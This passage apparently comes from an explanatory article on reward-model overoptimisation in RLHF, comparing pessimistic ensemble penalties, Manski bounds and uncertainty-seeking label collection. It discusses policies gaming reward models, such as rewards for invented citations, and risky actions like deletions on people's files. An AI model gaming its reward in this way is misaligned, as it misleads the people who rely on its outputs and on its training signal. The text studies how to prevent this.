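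Some methods use the minimum directly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for example, takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several models and combines it with the usual KL penalty.

The true reward can be lower than a pessimistic score, so the score is not a lower bound. If the true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the score is 1 when $\beta = 0.5$, and the true reward would be lower than that 16% of the time. When $\beta = 2$, the score is 1.75, and the true reward would be lower 40% of the time. The probabilities differ because $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and the developer didn't choose it to achieve any particular level of confidence.

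The two methods differ more seriously when the violation is structural. In the earlier example, all ten reward models would probably score invented citations as highly as genuine ones, so their disagreement and the resulting penalty would be close to zero. A Manski bound would still be wide, because its width depends on the share of uncovered cases, not on whether the models agree. But to use the bound, the developer has to know that invented citations are uncovered.

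Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it. They calculate that, with five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. Their work is theoretical and includes no training runs, though they cite experiments in which pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimisation.

Pessimism also discourages useful new behaviour. Suppose a new tool can do in one step what used to take an agent twenty. No labelled episode includes the tool, so the reward model's scores for using it are uncertain, and a pessimistic reward steers the policy away from it. The next round of labels then contains few examples of the tool, so the uncertainty remains.

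Research on collecting new labels recommends the opposite approach. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a reward bonus for responses the reward model is uncertain about, so that the policy tries them and people can judge them. Asghari and colleagues achieved a similar effect by labelling the pairs on which their networks disagreed most.

In a test environment, where a mistaken deletion does no harm, a developer can use a policy that seeks out uncertain actions, because each one produces a useful label. A policy that works on people's own files should avoid those actions until raters have judged them. Testing can't fill every gap in the data, since no test environment can produce the judgements people will make after their values change.
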